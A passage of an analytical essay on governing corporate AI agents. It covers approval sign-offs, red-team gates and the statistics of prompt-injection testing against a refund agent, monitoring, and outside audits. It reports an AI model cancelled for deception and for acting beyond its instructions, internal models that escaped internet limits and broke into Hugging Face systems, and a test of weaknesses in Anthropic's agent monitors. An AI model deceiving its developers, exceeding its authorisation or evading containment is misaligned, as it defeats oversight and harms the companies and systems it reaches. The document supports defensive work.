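If the security engineer refuses to sign off, the product manager can appeal to the finance director, whose accounts will show both the saved wages and any fraud losses. The director can overrule the refusal, but she has to sign in her own name with the test results in front of her. The launch might still be a bad business decision, but it would no longer count as an insecure deployment. Without this appeal, the security engineer would decide business questions she may know little about, and managers would start looking for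 ways to bypass her.

### Approving a deployment, a code change or an action

This kind of sign-off decides whether an agent should have certain access at all. The shop needs it once per agent and again at each renewal. Code review is a separate approval, in which a colleague checks that a change does what its author intended. The refund agent passed code review, and a better reviewer might have passed it too, because the code was fine.

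A company can also require approval for each action an agent takes, as Kiro does by default. Only this check could catch a particular fraudulent email, but it takes a lot of staff time. If a clerk spent two minutes on each of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests, the reviews would take 333 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs. If the clerk reviewed only requests involving a large sum or a new account, and there were 200 of those a month, spending ten minutes on each would take 33 hours.

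A company that has one of these approvals may think it has the others. For example, an engineer may say "security approved it" when the reviewer checked the code but never saw the list of permissions.

### Amazon's reported approval rules

After a deletion by Kiro interrupted Cost Explorer, Amazon added "mandatory peer review for production access" at AWS. The Stack pointed out that the company had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for an agent. The second omission matters because an engineer could run Kiro with access that a colleague had approved only for the engineer.

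Amazon's retail business reportedly went further after its March 2026 outages. According to the Financial Times, senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* adds that Amazon had always had code reviews, but a separate approval for AI output was new.

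In its published reply, Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, as Rogelberg reports.

Another internal document may explain part of the disagreement. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" with temporary practices that would bring "controlled friction" to changes in the most important retail systems. The policy covered about 335 systems whose failure can directly affect customers. If it applied to every change in those systems, AI-assisted or not, Amazon's denial would be accurate, but that still wouldn't explain the wording that the Financial Times quoted from the note. Perhaps Amazon planned the stricter rule and dropped it.

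Requiring sign-off for changes to important systems seems better to me than requiring it for AI-assisted changes. At a company that uses AI as heavily as Meta, a rule for AI-assisted changes would cover nearly everything junior engineers do. It could also miss the worst failures, such as the larger of Amazon's two big March outages, which had no reported link to AI.

These accounts include no incident figures from before and after the new practices, so they are evidence of what Amazon's managers thought would help, but not of whether it did.

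### What government agencies ask companies to check

On May 1, 2026, six government cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA (2026), the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, said the advice was meant to help organizations anticipate and reduce the risks of agents. Many of its recommendations would fit into a sign-off procedure, though the document does not set out a single one.

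The agencies want a trusted registry of agents, which the company regularly compares with the agents actually running. Systems should deny access to any agent missing from the registry. This would give engineers a reason to register their agents, because an unregistered agent couldn't log in. It would do less about shadow agents, since most systems would treat an agent that uses an employee's account as the employee.

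The company's policies should also define who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. Each agent should have only the permissions its task requires. It should start with little access and autonomy and get more as the company learns how it behaves. The company should be ready to withdraw that access and autonomy after failures.

The agencies recommend sorting individual actions by likely impact, probability and how easily someone could reverse the result. A person should approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

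In one of the document's scenarios, which is similar to the refund shop, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and, "to reduce friction", gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Later, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each step. A sign-off without an expiry date would have the same weakness as this one-time review.

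The agencies' general advice is much stricter than current practice. They think organizations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" until security methods mature. An agent that pays strangers, even with a $100 cap, does not seem to fit that description, nor does one that can change Amazon's live systems. The Australian Signals Directorate repeated the main points in July 2026, advising companies to start with lower-risk uses and keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

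This guidance is voluntary and contains no data on how well the measures work. The agencies also concede that current methods for evaluating agents can miss critical problems. An approver may therefore have complete test results and still not know whether the agent is safe.

### The evidence against outside approval

The best-known evidence against approvals comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA). In DevOps, the same people build and run a system, and they release small changes often. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* sorted survey respondents into four groups by how often their teams released software, how long a change took to reach production, how quickly they recovered from incidents and how many changes failed. A change failed if it degraded the service and needed a repair.

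Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group if their organization required approval for significant changes from a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that reviews proposed changes. DORA also found no link between formal approval and fewer failed changes.

DORA's explanation is that approvals encourage large releases. If each release has to wait two weeks for a committee, a team will save up its changes and release them together. When something breaks, the team then has to search through thirty changes for the cause instead of one or two. DORA found support for this in its data and warned that companies that react to failures by adding approvals will probably make things worse.

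An earlier book by DORA's researchers, *Accelerate* (2018), similarly found that outside approval correlated with slower delivery and recovery but not with the failure rate. The book calls such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. It drew on surveys from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

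The figure of 2.6 is less dramatic than it sounds because only 12% of respondents in 2019 were low performers. If half of all respondents had formal approval, about 17% of that half would have been low performers, compared with about 7% of the other half.

The design also can't show that approvals caused the poor results. DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people at one point in time and relied on their own reports of how their teams performed. It recruited them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so it mostly reached people who already knew about DevOps, many of whom probably dislike committees. More seriously, DORA itself observes that companies often add approvals after their releases have gone wrong. Suppose a bank with many failures sets up a board, and the board brings its failure rate down to average. A survey taken afterwards would show a slow bank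 with an average failure rate, and the board would appear to have achieved nothing.

Other sources report similar findings, with similar limits. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* found that the companies with the most effective change management relied more on automation and much less on manual approval. Research by Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, found that companies using cross-department approval committees had delivery scores 40% to 60% lower than those using even a very complex chain of approvals. But those scores measured how fast companies delivered, so they don't show whether the committees made anything safer.

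The UK's Financial Conduct Authority had records of about a million changes at the firms it studied. Boards at these firms approved more than 90% of major changes, and some firms did not reject a single one in 2019, according to High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023). The boards could have been rubber-stamping changes, or engineers could have been preparing better because they expected a review. If engineers know that a board will refuse a change without a recovery plan, they will write the plan before asking for approval, and the board will have no reason to refuse.

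### How far this applies to agents

DORA counted failures that disrupt a service, so its surveys are weak evidence about security, as is the count of reversed changes at the company that doubled its code output. The surveys also concern approval of software changes, which a busy company makes all day. The company launches new agents much less often, so a two-day wait for each would do less harm. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that teammates review individual changes, supported by automated tests. But it keeps a role for boards in major business decisions, including whether an early release is worth the risk. Launching the refund agent is such a decision, so DORA's advice is compatible with a deployment sign-off.

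That guidance still relies on the 2019 findings, and programming has changed a lot since then. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports that 95% of respondents relied on AI and that 30% had little or no trust in the code it produced. According to Harvey's summary of the research in *DORA 2025* (2025), AI let teams deliver more but often made their systems less stable. The instability could weaken the case against approvals, because there are more failures to catch, but the extra output could strengthen it, because a committee that was slow in 2019 would be even slower with twice as many changes.

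DORA's more recent work seems to support strong reviews as long as they don't delay work. Its May 2026 report warned that adopting AI multiplies problems at organizations without mature platforms and strong reviews, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). Harvey's *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), however, urges engineering leaders to move beyond bottlenecks such as code review.

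### Twelve minutes per change

Suppose a company has two reviewers who can each spend four hours a day on approvals, for a total of 480 minutes. If engineers submit 40 changes a day, the reviewers have 12 minutes for each change. If AI tools help the engineers submit 80, the reviewers have 6. The load per reviewer roughly doubled in this way at the company that set out to double its code output. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports similar pressure elsewhere.

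If a careful review takes half an hour, the two reviewers can do only 16 a day. With 80 arriving daily, the queue grows by 64 a day and reaches 320 by the end of the first week. A manager will complain about the delay long before then. The reviewers can keep up only by reading each description, checking that the automated tests passed and clicking "approve".

Reviewers may be conscientious, but an approval after six minutes of review looks the same in the records as one after an hour. The engineer may also test less carefully because she expects the reviewer to catch her mistakes, while the reviewer assumes she has tested thoroughly. In that case, requiring sign-off could leave the company worse off than having no sign-off.

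Signing off in a hurry also doesn't make a deployment secure. If the finance director approves the refund agent without reading the test report, she hasn't knowingly accepted the risk, even though she has the authority to. Similarly, Cabinet approval gave Robodebt little protection because the proposal ministers saw misstated the need for new legislation.

### Reserving people for the dangerous cases

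The usual response is to sort changes by risk. DORA lists "treating all changes equally" among the common mistakes, because reviewers then can't concentrate on the changes that need close attention. If 72 of the 80 daily changes are low-risk and can be checked by automated tests and colleagues on the same team, the two reviewers can spend an hour on each of the other eight.

Whether a sign-off catches a risky agent then depends on how the company chooses which changes a person reviews. A company that sorted changes by size would have classed the refund agent as harmless, because moving it into production took only a new address and a new credential. Sorting by permissions would have caught it, because any request for access to money, customer records or production would go to a person, however short the code.

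Software can apply some rules without a reviewer. For example, the payment system could issue agents only credentials that have a spending limit. The check would take a fraction of a second and be just as reliable in the week before the holidays. Somebody has to write the rule, and people will ask for exceptions, but those requests are worth a reviewer's time.

Companies can also make mistakes easier to undo. Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled as its developers adopted AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company responded by changing its testing, its monitoring of live systems and its capacity to roll back faulty updates. Rollback suits a music app, where a bad update may annoy listeners for ten minutes before the company reverses it. It doesn't help when an agent has paid a fraudster or emailed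 a confidential file to a stranger, so those actions have to be checked beforehand.

The agencies' guidance suggests having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and adding a person for high-stakes ones. This saves human time, but a second agent that reads the fraudster's email may follow the same hidden instructions as the first. Showing the second agent only the order, the amount and the destination account would be safer.

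The longer a sign-off takes, the more problems it has to catch to be worth the delay. Each week of delay costs the refund shop $2,500 in clerks' wages. Catching the broad credential would avoid about $24,000 of expected fraud in the first year, or $19,000 after subtracting the cost of the two-week fix. To pay for itself, a three-week sign-off would have to catch a problem that serious in about two out of five launches, while one that took a single working day would have to catch one in only one launch out of 38. So I think a fast sign-off for a few well-chosen requests is easy to defend, but a slow one for every request usually isn't.

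### Who judges the approver

The approver has incentives too. If the head of customer service writes the security engineer's annual review, refusing a deployment could cost the engineer her bonus. Uber's self-driving unit had a more direct conflict because the same person managed operations and safety. An approver should report to someone who gets no credit for launches. That person will still hear from every manager whose project is late, but never from the customers a refusal protected.

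It is hard to measure how well an approver does her job. If the company judges her by how quickly she decides, she can do well by approving everything, and if it counts breaches, she can do well by refusing everything or demanding so many documents that teams give up. Her refusal rate is also a poor measure, because a low rate may mean either that she is careless or that teams have learned to prepare properly.

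Breaches are also too rare to be a fair test. If she approved 20 agents, each with the 2% yearly risk from the earlier example, she would have a 67% chance of a year without a breach. If her carelessness doubled the risk, she would still have a 44% chance.

A company with many agents could test an approver by having a second expert re-examine a random sample of her decisions, including refusals, without knowing what she had decided. It could also slip in requests with known flaws, such as an agent with an unlimited credential. An approver who catches 95% of such flaws on average has a 91% chance of catching at least nine out of ten, while one who catches half has about a 1% chance. If the company also measured how long she takes to decide, she couldn't do well by being only fast or only strict.

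The refund shop launches too few agents for this, but it could ask an outside specialist to review one or two of the security engineer's decisions a year, and it could keep a record of appeals. If the finance director often overrules the engineer and the specialist agrees with the director, the engineer is probably too strict. If nobody has ever appealed, she may explain her decisions very well, or she may never have refused anything that mattered.

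## Red-team gates and outside audits

An approver can judge an agent only by the evidence she has, and a team in a hurry may give her very little. A red-team gate sets a minimum for that evidence by barring deployment until testers acting as attackers have tried to break the system and the results meet a set standard. The company chooses the standard before it sees any results, which makes it harder to decide later that a bad result is good enough.

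### A gate for the refund agent

At the refund shop, the security engineer and the finance director would begin by listing the outcomes they can't accept, such as a refund to an account that didn't pay for the order or an email that reveals a different customer's address. A rude reply would be a fault but needn't delay the launch. Each item should describe something the agent does, so that two people looking at the same test can agree on whether the attack worked.

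Next, they write down how many tests to run and what counts as a pass, for example 300 hostile emails with no unacceptable outcomes. If each email takes eight minutes to write and check, the testing takes 40 hours of work.

The engineer then attacks the agent as it will run in deployment, with the same model, instructions, tools and credential. A test on the dummy payment system could show that the agent tries to pay a fraudster, but not whether the real system would let the payment through. She can have the money sent to accounts the shop owns, so the shop loses nothing if an attack succeeds. Her emails should also vary. Some might hide instructions, others might claim false authority, and others might build up a story over several messages.

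When an attack works, the team repairs the agent and the tester tries the old emails again, along with new ones. She needs the new ones because the easiest repair is to block the exact email that succeeded, and an agent with that repair would pass a retest that used only the old emails. She decides whether to sign off after she has the results of every round, including the failed ones.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

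Suppose that all 300 attacks fail. The agent may still have some chance, p, of falling for any one attack. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that all 300 fail is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true rate p were 1%, the chance of a clean result would be about 5%, and lower at higher rates. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the rate. Dividing three by the number of tries gives approximately this bound.

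A fraudster can send as many emails as he likes. If each one has an independent 1% chance of working, his chance of at least one success in 500 tries is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. An agent can therefore pass the gate and still be almost certain to fail against a persistent attacker. To lower the upper bound to 0.1%, the engineer would need about 3,000 tries without a failure, which would take her ten weeks by hand. Even then, an agent right at the bound would give the fraudster a 39% chance of success in 500 tries. The bound is the highest failure rate that the test can't confidently rule out, so the agent's actual rate may be much lower.

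### Why real attacks are not independent

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, and real attempts aren't. Suppose the engineer's 300 emails are 50 versions each of six ideas, and the agent treats every version of an idea alike. She has then run only six tests. Six failed attacks leave an upper bound of 39%, so more than a third of the ideas a fraudster might try could still work. The number of different ideas in a test therefore matters more than the number of emails.

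A fraudster's tries aren't independent either. If he has only one idea and the agent resists it, sending 500 emails may gain him nothing, and the 99% figure would be far too high. But a skilled fraudster learns from each refusal, and once an email works he can send it again. Five hundred independent tries at 1% would bring in about five payments of $900. A fraudster who finds a reliable email on his hundredth try could also collect on the next 400, for as much as another $360,000.

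### Permissions and monitoring after a pass

For this reason, the shop still needs to limit the agent's access after it passes. With the $100 cap, those 400 successful attacks would cost at most $40,000. A limit on total refunds per day would reduce the loss further. Both limits apply even to attacks the engineer didn't think to test.

Monitoring helps because attackers usually fail many times before they succeed. Suppose the shop's software recognizes 5% of failed attacks and blocks the sender. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the fraudster has only about a one-in-six chance of getting a payment before the software blocks him. He can start again from another address, but by then the shop knows that somebody is attacking it.

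Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue for monitoring because companies test a system at one moment, while its users and attackers keep changing. Their main subject is harm to people at different ages, and they didn't run an experiment on monitoring. They cite Gradient Flow, which reported that fewer than half of organizations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitored their AI systems in production. They also cite the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that attackers injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organizations in 2025. These figures suggest that attacks happen and that many firms wouldn't notice one, but they don't show how many breaches monitoring would prevent.

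### How launch pressure weakens a gate

A team that wants to launch can make the gate easier to pass without breaking any rule, most simply by narrowing the scope of the test. The product manager might leave out attachments because customers seldom send them, or have the engineer test an early version of the agent that can't yet make payments.

A tight schedule has a similar effect. The agent in the original example fell for one hostile email in twenty, so at least one of 300 varied attacks would almost certainly succeed. If the holiday deadline leaves time for only 30, the agent has a 21% chance of resisting them all. The report might then truthfully state that no attack succeeded, and a busy director may not ask how many were tried.

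Teams can also retest until they pass. An agent with a true attack success rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent attempts without a successful attack. If the team can run the test ten times without really changing the agent, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. But a request for another round isn't necessarily dishonest, because a much better agent, with a true rate of 0.1%, would fail the gate about a quarter of the time. The shop can allow extra rounds if it counts all the results for the same version together.

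Testers may make the gate easier to pass if they report to the executive who wants the launch. They can choose attacks they expect to fail, stop as soon as the budget runs out, or decide that a doubtful case doesn't count. None of this requires falsifying results, and they may hardly notice they are doing it.

Williams and Scurrell argue that companies design internal evaluations to confirm that a product is ready, not to find as many failures as possible, and that competition shortens the time testers have to attack it. They conclude that self-evaluation is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". They infer this from companies' incentives and did not compare test schedules or count how often companies ignored bad results. They also point out that testers look for failures they can imagine. At the refund shop, the security engineer would think of hidden text, but a clerk who has handled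 complaints for ten years probably knows more about how customers cheat, and adding one to the red team would cost little.

### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

At least one company has stopped a major launch because of internal tests. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

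OpenAI had good commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes the company as releasing models "at breakneck speed", including GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before the cancellation. The cancelled model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, which is what customers want from an agent. OpenAI's decision to cancel it anyway counts against the claim that a company can't fail its own product.

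The decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence about how well OpenAI's tests work in general. It isn't clear from the reports whether the company had set a pass mark in advance or how close other models had come to failing. OpenAI may also have had less revenue to lose, because customers already had a strong new model in the recently launched GPT-6 Astra. The reported faults were in the model's own conduct, and a model that never deceives its developer could still follow a fraudster's hidden instructions. The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra would therefore not replace a gate at the refund shop.

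The decision concerned a product release. According to Ray, Jain wanted models to be safe inside OpenAI as well as after release, so the company recognizes that a model can do harm before any customer has it. But canceling a launch doesn't by itself stop employees from using the model.

### David Robinson's resignation

Five days after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports for 12 launches, announced in an essay in The Atlantic that he had resigned after three and a half years at the company. He wrote that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the company's "broken" culture rather than a missing rule.

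Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing in scale as systems became more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Simple arithmetic supports the first claim: if each of 12 launches had a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be 46%. He wanted releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as nuclear power plants do, according to Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

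OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It could also have said more in defense of trial and error. Customers find faults that no tester thought of, and a company that releases a system cautiously can fix them while they are small. This would be a sensible way for the refund shop to run an agent with a $100 cap, but not one that could delete the customer database, because the shop might discover the fault only after losing its data. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much damage one failure can do.

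Robinson saw a dozen launches up close, so his testimony about haste deserves more weight than an outsider's, but he is one former employee. In the passages quoted in the press, he doesn't allege that anyone shortened a particular test to earn a bonus or changed a result to meet a date. His account supports the first view's claim that launch pressure leaves less time for care, but it doesn't show that a reward caused any one failure.

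### Agents used inside the firm

The reports Robinson led accompanied product launches, but a gate at release would have come too late to prevent one of the failures he cited. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Outside evaluators have mostly had the same blind spot, because they typically test a model through an external connection shortly before its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they can examine the company's own agents, question staff and read internal documents. The paper describes two early attempts at this.

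In March 2026, one staff member of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

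These findings are empirical, but they come from only two short visits. The work at Anthropic shows that an outsider can find weaknesses the company has missed. It doesn't show how many remained or whether an internal tester given three weeks would have found the same ones. The limits at OpenAI show how much an investigation's value depends on access. The rest of the paper is argument and recommendation. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously, to cover the permissions of internal agents as well as monitoring and model behavior, and to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators.

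Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make a broader case for outside audits, again using argument and comparisons with other industries rather than measured results. They think auditors should examine how a company uses AI internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions, because harm can occur even if the company never releases the model. They also warn that an accurate finding may become misleading "within days or weeks" as the system changes. They want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate or audit AI, which would benefit if companies adopted the proposal.

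The paper sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second level covers the whole company and requires more confidential information. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now any audit depends partly on trusting the company being audited.

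### The White House deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should control and monitor their most advanced models, have an internal team check those controls, have an independent outsider assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee all three layers.

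The accord contained no deadlines, but the White House announced some on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, whatever the auditor later finds, so the deadline has the same weakness as a launch metric. The auditor may also start work a month before the company has settled its minimum standards. This could be useful if the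 auditor helps make the standards stricter, but the company could also write standards it already knows it can pass.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the accord covers training as well as deployment, and its controls should ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". On paper, this is broader than a product gate. An auditor could reasonably apply it to a developer's internal agents, such as those that broke into Hugging Face. It less clearly covers an ordinary permissions mistake, or a case like Meta's data exposure, in which a person acted on an agent's bad advice.

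The accord doesn't cover most companies that use agents. It applies to firms that train and deploy the most advanced models, so it would not require an audit of Accenture or the refund shop. Amazon isn't one of the six signatories. An audit of a model's developer also can't establish whether a customer has given an agent built on that model too much access.

Illinois has gone further than the accord in one respect. According to Charnock and colleagues, a 2026 state law, SB 315, requires large developers of advanced AI to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with its rules on safety frameworks. These frameworks must describe, among other things, how a company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. However, a company could comply with its framework and still have a badly configured agent that reads customer email.

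### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Under the White House timetable, the companies hire their auditors, so they will presumably choose and pay them too. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. In a hypothetical example, an audit firm earns $1 million a year from a client and has a 90% chance of keeping the contract each year. On average, it can expect nine more years of fees. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 60% and doesn't affect later renewals, it can expect only six. The harsh report therefore costs the firm $3 million in expected fees.

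An auditor might lose more from a damaged reputation, if other clients or regulators would stop trusting it after it missed a failure. But its reputation suffers only if somebody finds out that the audit was poor. As with the refund agent, years may pass without an attack, and a careless auditor could keep both the contract and its reputation.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine. They also want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign auditors for a fixed term and pay them from that fund. An auditor would then lose nothing by criticizing a company. But the body would need to choose auditors well, and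 few people have the skills to attack an advanced agent. Companies also have a legitimate interest in who sees their most sensitive systems, so they would need a way to object to a particular auditor without being able to reject every strict one.

It would be easier to have the board committee make the appointment. Directors are further from any single launch than the executive in charge of it, and under the accord they already receive the auditors' reports. But the board also answers to shareholders who profit from launches, so this reduces the conflict of interest without removing it. Similarly, the refund shop could have its finance director hire the outside tester, because the product manager would be tempted to choose whoever could finish before the holidays.

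Even an independent auditor can achieve little if nobody has to act on the findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a named senior employee be accountable for the company's response, that serious concerns go to the board, and that the company publish which recommendations it will adopt. They would give the company only a narrow right to remove sensitive details from the public report, and the auditor would indicate whether any removals affect the conclusions. They also think the most serious unresolved problems should go to a government body as such assessments mature. These steps still leave the launch decision to the company, unless its own rules or the law require it to wait for the auditor's approval.

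## Changing what is rewarded

Sign-offs, gates and audits are meant to stop an insecure agent when the people launching it already have reasons to hurry. A company can also change those reasons by changing what it measures or by paying people for security. Some of the largest technology companies have done one or the other since 2024, but several other ideas have never been properly tested on AI agents.

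### Amazon's normalized deployments

After closing KiroRank, Amazon turned to a measure called normalized deployments. Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* describes it as tracking how regularly engineers use AI to write useful code, rather than how many tokens they use. HKU SPACE's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development* defines a similar measure, normalized deployment velocity, as the number of features a team deploys per sprint (a short, fixed work period) relative to its earlier rate. A team that went from four features per sprint to twelve would score 3. In pilots at Amazon's retail business, the median gain was 4.5-fold, and one group began shipping features in an afternoon instead of two weeks.

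Deployments are harder to fake than token counts, because an agent can use many tokens summarizing old documents all night without deploying anything. Counting deployments may also reward some security work. If the refund shop replaced the clerks' credential with one with narrower permissions, that change could count as a deployment, though perhaps not if the shop counted only new features.

Counting deployments gives nobody credit for launching two weeks later or deciding not to launch. In the two-task model, it raises the reward for delivery. Padding a deployment count is also more dangerous than padding a token count, because every unnecessary deployment changes a live system. I therefore think counting deployments could be worse for security than counting tokens, even though it measures productivity better.

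Faster development makes the problem worse because security work then looks slow by comparison. If setting up a narrow credential takes two weeks, it doubles the time needed to ship a feature that takes two weeks to build, but it takes up nearly the whole project when the feature can be built in an afternoon.

Amazon has a partial answer to this. Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, summarizes a talk by AWS employees Eva Knight and Bethany Otto about balancing deployments with "tension metrics", such as the number of high-severity tickets. A team that deployed twice as often and caused twice as many outages would look bad on its ticket count. An interruption like the one in Cost Explorer would raise that count, but the clerks' credential would cause no ticket until a fraudster found it.

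*When the Agent Games Your Metric* (2026) objects that deployment frequency can't measure a developer's judgment, especially the ability to tell when an agent is wrong. It cites an Anthropic study in which developers who left all the coding to AI scored 50% on a test of how well they understood the code, compared with 67% for those who wrote it by hand. Developers who rely on AI this way could deploy more often while noticing fewer mistakes. DORA also warns against judging performance by activity metrics alone.

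Much depends on how hard managers push for more output. According to an internal document described in Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026), Amazon's retail division tracks weekly deployments per engineer and expects at least 25 teams to raise their output tenfold in 2026. At the company that only doubled its output per developer, about a third of pull requests ended up with no human review.

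### Amazon's October memo

In October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), about how to use AI and measure its use. The memo calls token usage, tool adoption and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" metrics. According to the memo, Amazon uses them because long-term outcomes arrive late and are hard to measure or to separate from other trends. The same difficulties help explain why companies rarely reward security.

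The memo keeps the metrics anyway, because they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that it advises managers to find out why the lowest tenth of employees by AI use are using so little, and whether the output of the highest tenth has risen to match their use. Checking the heaviest users should discourage them from padding their use. But there will always be a lowest tenth, however much everyone uses AI, so employees near the bottom may feel a pressure that a fixed quota would not create. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) points out that the memo does not say whether the metrics count in formal reviews or promotions.

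The memo says engineers who find that AI doesn't help their work should document why and tell their manager, and it calls this "a finding, not a failing". This smaller change may be the most useful one for security. The instruction is about whether AI helps, but an engineer who thinks an agent is too risky for a job could reasonably make the same kind of report.

### Meta drops token counts

Meta's September 2026 guidance ruled out using adoption dashboards, as well as judging engineers by token counts. According to 龙, the company also removed from its career guidelines instructions to use AI for particular tasks. Pearl, citing Wired, reports that employees may now reach their goals with "AI or other means" and that some were relieved.

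Meta still wanted its staff to use agents. At about the same time, it encouraged but did not require them to try Hatch, an unreleased agent that uses more tokens than ordinary chatbots and coding tools. Engineers now have less reason to waste tokens, but the guidance still rewards speed, so an engineer who skips a check to finish sooner could do as well under it as before.

### Cost or safety

The evidence suggests that both companies made their changes mainly because of cost. In its memo, Amazon warned against turning usage metrics into targets, citing higher costs and needless complexity. The Information (2026) reported in June that Meta, only weeks after pushing employees to adopt AI tools, would limit their token use because its AI costs had reached billions. Other firms had the same problem. Uber used up its 2026 token budget in four months, according to heise. Agarwal and colleagues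 note that the company that doubled its pull requests per developer increased its AI spending at least twentyfold, so each pull request cost nearly ten times as much in AI use.

Meta may also have had a legal reason for its new guidance. Holland & Hart, a law firm, describes a lawsuit that 26 current and former employees filed in July 2026. They allege that Meta chose whom to lay off based partly on their use of AI tools, and that this penalized people who had been on protected leave. These allegations have not been proved. Meta issued the guidance seven weeks after the suit was filed, but the link is a guess based only on that timing.

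None of these accounts gives security as a reason for the changes, so the changes may not last if token prices fall. If prices fell by 90%, padding that now costs a company $100 million a year would cost $10 million, and its leaders might stop objecting. In the meantime, a spending limit could help security a little by giving employees a reason not to leave agents running all night.

### Microsoft links pay to security

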